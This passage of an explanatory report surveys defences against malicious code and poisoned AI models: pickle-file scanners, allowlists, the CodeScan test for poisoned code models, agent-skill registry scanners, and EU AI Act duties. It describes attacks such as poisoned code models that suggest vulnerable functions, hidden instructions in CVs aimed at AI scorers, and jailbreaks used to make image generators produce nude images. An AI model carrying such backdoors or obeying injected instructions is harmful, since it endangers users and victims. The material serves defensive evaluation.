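Zhao and colleagues then ran MalTotal on about 120,000 GitHub projects, at a cost of $338, and it flagged 1,553. Security researchers confirmed that 564 were malicious and previously unknown. They rejected 502 as false alarms, many of them legitimate tools for controlling or monitoring computers, and set aside 487 that were openly labelled as malware collections or as tools for security research or testing. Only 36% of the flagged projects were confirmed as malicious, far below the precision in the table. Malicious projects are much rarer on GitHub than in the test sets, so even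 a false alarm rate of about 0.4% produces hundreds of errors. The reviewers looked only at flagged projects, so nobody knows how many malicious ones MalTotal missed.

MalTotal reads only a project's own source code, so it cannot detect a harmless-looking project that depends on a malicious package.

### Running the code and watching it

*Dynamic analysis* runs the code and records what it does, including which files it opens, which programs it starts and which computers it contacts. The operator normally runs the code in a *sandbox*, an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it. Disguising the code's text is less useful against this method because the harmful action is visible when it happens.

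Malicious behaviour may not happen during a sandbox test. For example, a logic bomb set to go off next month will look harmless today. The sandbox also needs rules for deciding which actions are suspicious, since ordinary programs open files and use the network all the time.

Kellas and colleagues tested a dynamic scanner called ModelTracer, which loads a model file and checks for a small set of suspicious actions. It raised no false alarms on 252 harmless files but missed 40 of 84 malicious ones because the set was too small.

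### Model files that run code

Opening a trained model can run a program, even though the model consists mostly of numbers. This can happen when the model is saved with *pickle*, the standard way to save data in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and a small interpreter carries them out when someone loads the file. Some instructions create simple values such as numbers, while others import a Python function by name and call it.

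A software library might have a good reason to call functions when a pickle file loads, such as using one of its own to rebuild a complicated model. But a pickle file can name almost any function that Python can reach, including one that runs operating-system commands. The victim's computer calls that function while loading the file, before anyone has used the model.

Hugging Face introduced a safer format, SafeTensors, in 2022. It stores only a model's weights, so loading a file does not run any code from it. But pickle remains common. Kellas and colleagues found that about 45% of Hugging Face projects with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files in March 2025. About 21% offered no other format.

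Many scanners for pickle files use a *denylist*, a list of forbidden functions. Any function missing from the list gets through, so the scanner's developers have to think of every function that could do harm, in Python and in every library the user might have installed. An *allowlist* names the functions that a file may use and blocks all others, so developers only have to know which functions harmless models need. They will miss some of these too, but the user will notice when a harmless model fails to load, whereas a gap in a denylist may go unnoticed until after an attack.

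An allowlist can block too much. PyTorch, the most popular library for building models, has a restricted loader that uses one allowlist for everyone. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular projects that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained a model that this loader would refuse. Some libraries, such as flair, which is used for language tasks, respond by switching the restricted loader off. A harmless flair model with more than a million downloads also triggers a warning from Hugging Face's scanner, so its users have neither the loader's protection nor a reliable scan.

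PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate allowlist for each type of model. It starts from the model's definition in its library's source code and records every type of object the model can contain. It then does the same for the definitions of those objects, and continues until it finds no new types. This produces one list of things the file may import and a much shorter list of functions it may call. For the flair library, the first list has 1,186 entries and the second has 62.

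PickleBall then replaces Python's pickle loader and enforces the lists. If loading a file would import anything else, PickleBall inserts a dummy object instead and raises an error only if the program later uses it. This keeps a model working if the blocked item was only a leftover, such as a record of its training. Making the lists takes about 14 seconds per library, and enforcing them adds about 2% to the loading time.

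The comparison used the same 84 malicious and 252 harmless files for each tool.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files stopped or flagged | Harmless files blocked or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist, without running the file | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelTracer | Denylist, while loading the file | 44 (52%) | 0 (0%) |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | One allowlist for all models | 84 (100%) | 95 (38%) |
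| PickleBall | An allowlist for each type of model | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |

Both allowlists stopped every malicious file, while both denylists missed some. Five of the nine files that ModelScan missed used functions that were not on its denylist. These results may overstate how well denylists work, because earlier scans had found 82 of the 84 malicious files, so the collection probably leaves out attacks that scanners tend to miss.

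Refusing one harmless model in five would still annoy many users. But 44 of PickleBall's 51 false alarms came from two versions of the image-recognition software YOLO, whose files refer to the same functions by inconsistent names, a problem that looks fixable. Other parts of the system also need work, since Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

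An attacker might also do harm by combining functions that PickleBall permits. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but have not ruled it out. PickleBall does not examine a model's weights, so a model with a backdoor in its weights would load normally.

### Testing the model that writes the code

A code-writing model can be safe to load and still do harm through the code it suggests. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, give the example of a programmer building a web page. A clean model suggests the standard function for displaying the page, which makes untrusted text harmless, while a model trained on poisoned data suggests a similar-looking function that lacks this protection. The flaw looks like an honest mistake but is deliberate. Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which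 disguised versions of such code got past CodeQL and several other static analysis tools.

The scanner CodeScan tests the model itself. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to complete the planted code once its first token is in place, whatever the program is about. The tester chooses a type of vulnerability and supplies 20 unfinished programs that a clean model would complete safely. CodeScan adds the same token to the end of each program, lets the model continue them and compares the results. It repeats this with one token after another from a large vocabulary.

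The completions may use different names for the same thing, so CodeScan reduces each line to its structure by replacing names and values with placeholders. It keeps a structure if more than five completions share it and it is at least twice as common as the next one. In less clear cases, CodeScan calculates the *entropy* of the results,

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of completions with structure *i* and *K* is the number of structures. Entropy is highest, at $\log_2 K$, when all the structures are equally common. If it is above 85% of that maximum, CodeScan decides that there is no pattern. For example, if 20 completions fall into groups of 7, 6, 4 and 3, the entropy is 1.93 out of a possible 2, or 96%, so CodeScan moves on to the next token.

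Harmless code is often repetitive, so repetition alone does not prove poisoning. A list of the months, for example, looks much the same in any program. CodeScan uses OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to check the repeated code for the chosen vulnerability, and flags the scanned model only if GPT-5 mini finds it.

Yan and colleagues chose GPT-5 mini after testing language models on vulnerable code that they had disguised. On samples disguised to get past GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini found the vulnerability in about 95% of cases. GPT-4 found it in only 12%, partly because the disguises were designed to get past it. All the samples were vulnerable, so the test did not measure false alarms.

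The full evaluation covered 117 models, 111 of them with about 7 billion weights. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models of this size, though its precision figures imply it recovered the wrong code from three of them. It also flagged 7.4% of clean models on average, compared with 70.4% for BAIT, an earlier method that compares exact tokens instead of structures. Sending every completion straight to GPT-5 mini worked nearly as well as CodeScan but took three times as long.

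These results are strong, but the tester has to name each type of vulnerability in advance. The main experiments covered three well-known types, and Yan and colleagues do not intend CodeScan to discover unusual ones. A model that passes may therefore still have been poisoned to produce a flaw the tester did not name. The researchers also poisoned all the test models themselves, using four published attacks on Python code, so CodeScan's accuracy on models poisoned by real attackers is unknown.

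### Why no scanner can always be right

Some of these errors come from short lists and unfinished engineering, but better engineering could not remove them all. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether each has a given non-trivial behaviour. A behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't; sending customers' photos to a stranger is one example. The theorem applies to what a program does, not to its text, so a scanner can still determine with certainty whether a file contains a particular word.

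If someone had a perfect detector of photo theft, they could use it to determine whether any program finishes. For any program *P*, they could write a new program that runs *P* in a sealed simulation and then, if *P* finishes, sends the photos to a stranger. The new program steals photos exactly when *P* finishes, so checking it with the detector would reveal whether *P* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for all programs, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

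Rice's theorem applies however long the scanner runs, unlike the theorem of Ball and colleagues, which applies only to prompt filters much faster than the model. Rice's theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory, but a real computer has far too many possible states for a scanner to check them all. A scanner can still be right about a particular program, and many programs are easy to judge, such as a ten-line script that only adds up numbers.

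Scanners have to approximate in the remaining cases. Suppose a program sends out photos only if some complicated condition is true, and the scanner can't determine whether it ever will be. The scanner can *over-approximate* by assuming that anything the program might do will happen. It then catches every theft of this kind but also flags programs in which the condition is never true. Or it can *under-approximate* by reporting only what it has confirmed, which avoids those false alarms but misses some thefts. Dynamic analysis under-approximates because it observes only some possible runs. A scanner can also return "unknown" and leave the decision to a person.

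An allowlist avoids the need to predict behaviour. Each time a file tries to call a function, PickleBall only has to check whether the function is on the list, which a program can always do correctly. The list itself is approximate. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of a library sometimes includes functions that a model does not need, which gives an attacker more functions to use. It also leaves out some that a model needs, so a harmless model may fail to load.

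## How often do code scanners miss malicious code or disagree?

The best evidence comes from public registries, where people publish agent skills for others to install, because several scanners have examined the same skills there. Much of the data comes from ClawHub, the registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. Skills mix scripts with written instructions, so the results may not carry over to ordinary software packages.

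### Three scanners on one registry

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of scanner on 67,453 ClawHub skills in a snapshot from 31 May 2026. VirusTotal passes each skill's files to about 70 antivirus engines. A static analyser searches the text and code for risky patterns. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to judge what powers a skill requests and whether it discloses them. A "suspicious" or "malicious" result counted as a flag.

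At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8% of the registry. All three flagged only 468, or 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner.

These figures overstate how much the scanners disagree. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of all skills, while VirusTotal flagged 7.75% and the static analyser 6.6%, so most of SkillSpector's flags could not have had a match. Of the skills that only one scanner flagged, SkillSpector flagged 91%. But it also flagged 79% of the skills that the static analyser flagged. VirusTotal and the static analyser are fairer to compare because their flag rates are similar, and they do disagree. VirusTotal flagged only 13% of the skills that the static analyser flagged, not much more than its rate for the whole registry.

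The registry also gives each skill an overall verdict.

| Registry's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analyser flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector flagged a smaller share of the malicious skills than of the clean ones. Koc and colleagues think this is because the evidence against malicious skills is mostly in their bundled files or publishing history, which SkillSpector does not fully examine.

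A language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, produced the verdicts from the three scanners' results and other information about each skill, so they are not an independent check on the scanners. VirusTotal's 72.8% may partly reflect how much weight the model gave to VirusTotal's results. Koc and colleagues, who work for NVIDIA and the foundation behind OpenClaw, warn against treating the verdicts as the truth.

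Scanners disagree on other registries too. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from the Skills.sh registry. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

### Checking the flags against human judgement

Overlap between scanners does not show which of them is right. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared human reviewers' judgements of a sample of ClawHub skills with the results of a static analyser, a language-model scanner and VirusTotal.

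The study started with 61,990 skills for which all three scanners had given a clear result. To be sure which files belonged to each skill, it kept only those whose current version exactly matched a copy archived in March 2026. This left only 276 skills, 122 of them with at least one flag. The study then drew a random sample of 180 that included every combination of flags, and weighted the results to represent all 276.

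Two reviewers, with seven and five years' experience, read each skill without seeing the scanners' results. They judged whether it raised a definite concern that a person should look into, for example about privacy or money. Access to sensitive data alone was not enough. After discussing their disagreements, they flagged 69 skills and did not flag the other 111.

| Scanner | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
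|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 18.72% | 67.40% |
| Static analyser | 21.67% | 4.62% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 15.46% | 50.74% |

Even the best scanner missed nearly two in five of the skills that the reviewers would have flagged. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged 24%. The rates in the table imply that the reviewers would have flagged about 39% of the whole pool, so a scanner that picked skills at random would have had a precision of about 39%, only somewhat lower than VirusTotal's.

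This is a harsh test for VirusTotal, which looks for known malware, not poor disclosure. The reviewers' standard was much broader than malice, so the table does not show that scanners miss 39–78% of malicious skills. The pool also excluded every skill changed since March, and scanners may do better or worse on newer ones.

### One scanner with very different error rates

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 80 skills already labelled malicious and 60 labelled harmless. Cisco's Skill Scanner caught 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the harmless ones. A collection of general malware rules for a tool called YARA also caught 73, but flagged 49 harmless skills. Microsoft's tool for finding backdoors in packages caught only 26 and flagged 17 harmless skills. On average, YARA and the Microsoft tool each raised more alerts per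 harmless skill than per malicious one, so a high number of alerts from either tool did not indicate that a skill was malicious.

Cisco's scanner has an optional language model. When Truong-Le and colleagues turned it on, using the small model Qwen3 8B, the scanner caught fewer malicious skills (68) and flagged more harmless ones (40) than it did without the model.

In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Adding a language model to Cisco's scanner raised the share of malicious skills it caught from 36% to between 88% and 95%, while its false positive rate rose by only about five percentage points.

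Two other papers report results for the same scanner. *SkillSentry* (2026) tested it with a language model on the SkillTrustBench benchmark. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) tested it on 65 malicious and 13 harmless skills.

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Language model | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
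| Truong-Le and colleagues | None | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% |
| Yang and colleagues | None | 36% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues | Three larger models | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| *SkillSentry* | Yes | 97% | 54% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Apparently none | 15% | 0% |

Much of this spread probably comes from different rules for turning alerts into a verdict. Without the language model, Truong-Le and colleagues counted a skill as flagged if it had at least one alert of any severity, while Yang and colleagues required an alert rated high or critical. The first rule flags more skills, both malicious and harmless.

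The rule also complicates the finding that a language model made Cisco's scanner worse. With the model on, Truong-Le and colleagues switched to the scanner's own safe-or-unsafe verdict, which ignores milder alerts. According to Yang and colleagues, the model can add alerts or make them more severe but can't remove any, so the drop from 73 to 68 probably comes from the stricter rule. The rule doesn't explain the increase in false alarms, because a stricter rule should have reduced them. The increase suggests that the small model rated many harmless skills as serious threats.

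A scanner's measured performance also depends on which skills it is tested on. Most of the 78 skills in the test by Etteib and colleagues were ones that their own scanner had flagged, so the test favoured it over Cisco's. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that VirusTotal's true positive rate differed by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills they used. It ranked near the bottom on their full benchmark but at the top on skills collected from real registries. About 81% of the collected skills came from two accounts and were largely part of a single campaign to steal cryptocurrency, which antivirus engines had presumably learned to recognise.

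Simple text classifiers do worse on unfamiliar sources, as the input detectors did in Fomin's tests. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined skills from 13 public sources and withheld whole sources from training. Their best classifier caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from the withheld sources, but it also flagged 62.4% of the harmless ones.

### Where the errors come from

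Yang and colleagues manually reviewed the detectors' mistakes. More than a third of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to passwords, keys or local files. The detectors had flagged sensitive actions without checking whether the skill needed them. For example, one detector blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent its access key to a server, but the server belonged to the service that had issued the key.

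The two main types of detector missed malicious content for different reasons. Detectors that used only rules mostly failed to find it. In 64% to 90% of their misses, depending on the detector, those with a language model had found the content but rated it too mild to block or dismissed it on review. A model that is better at spotting attacks would not fix these cases unless the detector also made better decisions about what it had found.

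The most accurate combination was skill-vetter, a set of written instructions for a coding agent, running on the model Qwen3.6. It caught 93% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter caught slightly more malicious skills but flagged 31% of harmless ones. ClawHub's own rule-based detector raised no false alarms but caught only 7.4% of malicious skills. On a real registry, where malicious skills are rare, even the most accurate combination would raise mostly false alarms. If ClawHub has 206 malicious skills among 67,453, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would raise about 22 false alarms for every malicious skill it caught.

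Running a skill can help separate harmful actions from merely sensitive ones. Truong-Le and colleagues built a system in which language models judge each skill from several kinds of evidence, and tested it on their 140 skills.

| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents | 54 | 21 |
| Contents and static analysis | 28 | 3 |
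| Contents and sandbox run | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

With all the evidence included, the system caught as many malicious skills as Cisco's scanner did with its language model turned on, and raised an eighth as many false alarms. But the system also used far larger models, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of the sandbox. The comparison within the table is more informative because the same models judged all four kinds of evidence. In that comparison, the sandbox made the biggest difference. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once and did not test the system against adaptive attackers.

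### How the surrounding project changes the verdict

Many skills are part of a larger software project, and behaviour that looks alarming in isolation can make sense in the context of the whole project. For example, a skill that runs commands on a remote server is odd by itself but normal in a project for managing servers.

Holzbauer and colleagues took skills that both Cisco's scanner and a GPT-5.3 analysis had flagged as high risk. They had a language model read parts of the surrounding project and judge whether the skill fitted the project. Only 15 of the 2,887 combinations of skill and project (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This second check cost at most about a cent per combination, so a registry could afford to run it regularly.

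The 99.48% of flags that the analysis dismissed may not all have been false alarms. A skill remained suspicious only if its project also looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an otherwise ordinary project could pass. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them harmless. That is reassuring, but even if one project in seven were malicious, a random sample of 18 would include no malicious projects about 6% of the time. The analysis also left out ClawHub, whose skills had no linked project to examine.

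Context is less trustworthy when it comes from the person who wrote the code. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that descriptions attached to a code change can sway language models that review it.

### Reviewers disagree too

All these error rates depend on how someone judged which skills are malicious. Etteib and colleagues ran their own scanner on about 135,000 skills from three registries, and two of the researchers then independently reviewed 359 flagged skills.

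| Reviewers' conclusion | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Dual-use, such as tools for security testing | 80 |
| False alarm | 27 |
| Disputed | 121 |

The reviewers could not agree on a third of the skills, even though they had the complete files and used shared categories. Etteib and colleagues report a precision of 83%, based only on the 158 skills that the reviewers agreed were either malicious or false alarms, of which 131 were malicious. Across all 359 skills, precision is 36% if only the confirmed malicious skills count as correct, and 92% if the dual-use and disputed skills count too.

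Whether a skill is rated malicious depends partly on whose harm counts. Etteib and colleagues called a skill malicious only if it would harm the person installing it, that person's system or the agent's work. ClawHub's verdict is broader. It rated one skill malicious for openly promoting ways around websites' bot checks, even though the person installing it may want that. Under the narrower definition, this skill would probably count as dual-use.

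Researchers sometimes disagree about whether a skill is malicious. Yang and colleagues rechecked 157 skills that earlier researchers had confirmed as malicious, and agreed that only 95 were. They judged 34 to be harmless and left out the other 28, which were risky without being malicious or had an unclear purpose. They made similar exclusions from a second collection of real skills. The exclusions made the labels cleaner but removed some of the cases that a scanner would find hardest. Wang and colleagues found 34 skills that one dataset labelled malicious and another labelled harmless, and excluded them from their tests.

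### Is disagreement a sign of error?

If scanners all answer the same yes-or-no question, at least one of them must be wrong whenever they disagree. For three scanners with error rates $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$, this means

$$e_1 + e_2 + e_3 \ge d$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which they disagree. Xiong and Zhang found disagreement on 23,702 of the 61,990 skills, or 38%, so the average error rate would have to be at least 12.7%. It could be much higher, because scanners can also agree and all be wrong.

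Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners check for different things, so disagreement does not mean they are deficient. VirusTotal looks for known malware, while SkillSpector looks for capabilities that could do damage if misused. One ClawHub skill copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the access that the user's notes program already has. It got SkillSpector's highest risk score and a clean verdict from the registry. Both results are reasonable, since the skill has sensitive access and discloses it.

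This explains much of the disagreement on ClawHub, where nearly all the flags mean "suspicious" rather than "malicious". It doesn't explain why a single scanner gives different verdicts on the same skill, at least one of which must be wrong whatever question the scanner is meant to answer. Yang and colleagues ran four detectors three times each on the same skills, with the same language model and settings. On one collection of skills from real registries, the verdict changed between runs for 57% of skills with SkillSpector, 64% with Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard and 16% with Cisco's scanner. The detectors' overall accuracy scores varied much less, because errors on some skills in one run were offset by errors on others in the next.

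Scanners with different purposes don't necessarily cover each other's gaps. Xiong and Zhang point out that a small overlap in what scanners flag could mean that each finds real problems the others miss, or that each makes its own mistakes. Their review suggests some of both, since every scanner found some of the skills that worried the reviewers but also raised false alarms.

How a registry combines the results therefore matters a great deal. The table shows the effect of three possible rules on ClawHub, based on the registry's own verdicts.

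| Rule for blocking a skill | Malicious skills blocked (of 206) | Clean skills blocked (of 41,743) |
|---|---|---|
| Any scanner flags it | 156 | 15,273 |
| VirusTotal flags it | 150 | 1,847 |
| All three scanners flag it | 14 at most | 468 at most |

Requiring scanners to agree before blocking a skill would let through nearly all the malicious ones, because SkillSpector flagged only 14 of them. Blocking on any flag would stop six more malicious skills than VirusTotal alone, but would also block more than 13,000 extra clean ones. The comparison favours VirusTotal because its results helped determine the verdicts. SkillSpector's flags are still a poor reason to block a skill automatically, but they could show users what access a skill requests before they install it.

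## What does the law require of these safeguards?

Since 2 December 2026, a company that offers an image generator in the EU can break the EU AI Act by having inadequate safeguards against certain kinds of abuse. From December 2027, providers of high-risk AI systems will also have to protect them against adversarial inputs and poisoned components. The Act does not name a detector that companies must use or set an error rate that a detector must meet. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Act covers every provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

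### The original prohibitions

Article 5 has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025.

| Practice | When the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people | The system distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or poverty | As above |
| Social scoring | The score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
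| Predicting whether someone will commit a crime | The prediction rests only on profiling or personality traits |
| Scraping facial images | The collection is untargeted and feeds a facial recognition database |
| Inferring emotions | The system operates in a workplace or school, without a medical or safety reason |
| Sorting people by biometric data | The aim is to infer traits such as race, religion or political opinions |
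| Identifying people remotely in real time | Police do it in public places, outside a few narrow exceptions |

Most of these bans depend on purpose, setting or effect, which may not be visible in a request or a program. The Act normally bans employers from using software to read emotions from employees' faces, but this ban doesn't cover a cinema that uses the same software on its audience, though other rules may. A scanner would give the same result for both copies because the code is identical. *Prohibited practices*, by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, accordingly describes Article 5 as needing a case-by-case assessment.

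In its February 2025 guidelines on these bans, the European Commission expects providers to build in effective and verifiable safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, where feasible and proportionate, and to rule out prohibited uses in their contracts with customers. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding and leaves authoritative interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. The eight bans themselves don't mention safeguards against misuse, so it is unclear how much a good filter would help a provider accused of breaking a ban.

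### The two new bans

The Digital Omnibus added two bans in which safeguards are part of the legal test. One covers intimate images, video and audio made without consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material.

The new bans followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could have Grok undress real people in photos by supplying a picture and a few words. At least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse resulted, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has, since the Digital Services Act already requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks of this kind. The new bans also cover AI systems that have no connection with a large platform, because they apply to the system itself.

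The ban on intimate images is fairly narrow. It covers a person's intimate parts and sexually explicit activity, but not a realistic picture of someone partly undressed if neither appears. The person has to look realistic but the setting doesn't, so the ban would cover a lifelike nude of a real person on the Moon but not a cartoon. It allows edits to an existing intimate picture, such as brightening it or replacing its background, if they don't expose more of the body or change the nature of the sexual activity.

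Consent must be explicit, informed and specific to the generation or edit. Agreeing to pose for a photo does not count as consent to an AI edit of it.

The ban on child sexual abuse material applies regardless of consent, and the exemption for minor edits does not cover such material. The ban has an exception where national law recognises a "without right" defence, meaning the person had a lawful reason for the conduct. According to the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles), this can include police investigations and legitimate red-teaming to check that a system complies. A company that wants to test its filter by trying to produce such material therefore needs to check national law first.

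### When weak safeguards break the law

The European Union limited both bans through a new Article 5(1a). For a provider, the test has three steps:

1. Is making the banned material the system's intended purpose? If so, placing it on the market breaks the ban, however good its filters are.
2. If not, is the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome of the system's design, training or features, without significant technical modification? If it isn't, the provider has not broken the ban.
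3. If it is, does the system have reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome and correct misuse that someone observes or reports? The provider breaks the ban only if it does not.

An app intended for intimate images can still be legal if it makes them only with the consent of the person shown. Its provider should then have a way to collect and demonstrate that consent.

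Article 5(1a) sets no numerical threshold for "reproducible". A request that works one time in ten probably qualifies, but a single result that nobody can repeat presumably does not. The condition about technical modification probably also separates attacks, since typing a jailbreak requires no modification of the system, but retraining a downloaded model until it stops refusing would normally be a significant modification.

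Recital 12 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, lists examples of safeguards. Some change the model, such as cleaning its training data and training it to refuse. Others are detectors or similar tools, namely prompt guardrails that work while the system runs, content classification and filtering, and abuse detection. The list also includes output controls, usage restrictions and procedures for reporting and acting on abuse. The measures "could include" these examples, so no single one is compulsory. Scanning for injected code is not on the list.

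Under the same recital, adequate preventive measures must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the banned material. Providers must account for known and reasonably foreseeable misuse, including foreseeable ways to bypass the safeguards without significant technical modification.

A provider could meet one of these conditions without meeting another. Adaptive attacks got past most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, so installing the best filter on the market could match the state of the art but might not reduce the likelihood of abuse enough. The standard also changes over time, so a filter that was among the best in 2026 may not be good enough two years later, even if it performs as well as before.

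Article 5(1a) refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, while the recital requires only a sufficient reduction in its likelihood. Recitals help courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. "Reliably" most plausibly does not mean "always", because otherwise the recital's reference to reducing the likelihood would be pointless. How much abuse may still get through is an open question, and the answer may differ between adult images and child abuse material.

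What is reasonable depends on the system and how the provider releases it. A provider that runs its system through a website keeps control of it and can follow up misuse, within the limits of data protection law, and repair the filter for everyone at once. Someone who has released a model for download cannot recall the copies. The recital mentions open-source release as a factor in judging corrective measures, but does not exempt such releases.

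### Applying the bans to the image-editing service

The company that runs the image-editing service is its provider. A business that uses the service in its work is a deployer. The deployer's duty is much simpler, because it breaks the bans only if it uses the system in order to make the banned material.

| Situation | The image company | A business customer |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells the service as a way to undress people without their consent | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban if it uses the service for that |
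| Users can easily make banned images because there are no safeguards, but an advertising agency only retouches photos of shoes | Breaks the ban | Does not break the ban |
| A magazine gets round good safeguards to undress a celebrity | Probably does not break the ban if it then fixes the gap | Breaks the ban |
| The safeguards were good at launch, but the company ignores reports of a jailbreak that works | Probably breaks the ban | Depends on the customer's own purpose |
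| A harmless request produces a nude by accident | Depends on whether the result is reproducible and on the safeguards | Does not break the ban |

The ignored jailbreak shows why a provider can't rely on a filter just because it once performed well. The provider needs a way to learn about failures, such as a reporting button or a search for suspicious accounts, and someone to act on what it learns.

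The user who uploads a stranger's photo may not appear in the table, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If the user is acting privately, the Act does not ban what they are doing, though criminal law might. The provider must still have safeguards, so in the most common kind of abuse it may be the only party with a duty under the Act.

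The company must also decide how to handle consent, which its filter cannot detect. It could ask for proof of consent before any nude edit, but that would be intrusive and people could lie. It could instead block all nudity, which goes further than the law requires but which a detector might be able to recognise from the request and the picture. Many general-purpose services would probably find the second policy easier to defend.

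### High-risk systems and Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) is the Act's most direct rule on adversarial inputs, but it applies only to *high-risk* AI systems. These are mainly systems for sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and exams, and safety components of certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The program that scores CVs for a recruiter is therefore high-risk, but the image service is not.

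High-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The provider's technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for

- *data poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with the training data;
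- *model poisoning*, in which an attacker tampers with ready-made components used in training;
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err;
- attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

Prompt injection is not on this list, but it seems to be covered. The applicant who hides an instruction in a CV is an outsider supplying an input designed to produce a wrong score. A jailbreak fits less well, because the person attempting it may be an authorised user and may want an accurate but forbidden answer.

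The law only partly covers injected code. If a provider builds on a model with a backdoor in its weights, that is a clear case of model poisoning. A malicious software package has no category of its own, so it would fall under the general duty to resist outsiders.

The words "where appropriate" leave the provider some choice. A medical device that receives readings only from its own sealed sensor has little need for a prompt injection filter, while a CV scorer has more need for one because it processes documents from strangers. The provider must demonstrate compliance in its technical documentation, so it should be ready to justify leaving out an obvious measure. Detection is only one of the five kinds of measure, and a provider that could detect attacks but had no plan for responding to them would struggle to show compliance.

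The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as CV scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. The European Union said one of the main reasons was that technical standards were late. A provider that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply. Until those standards exist, each provider has to work out for itself what resilience against adversarial examples means in practice.

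A provider that lawfully places one unit of a CV scorer on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A recruiter could therefore buy a CV scorer in 2028 that has no protection against hidden instructions, and the provider might not be breaking Article 15(5).

### The Cyber Resilience Act

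Under Article 42(3) of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus added, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. The product and the manufacturer's processes must satisfy that law's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's declaration of conformity must cover the level of protection that Article 15 requires. The rule already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the EU repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

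The shortcut covers only cybersecurity, so the provider must separately meet Article 15's requirements on accuracy and on robustness against errors. A manufacturer that takes this route must still address adversarial inputs, because its declaration has to cover the protection that Article 15 requires.

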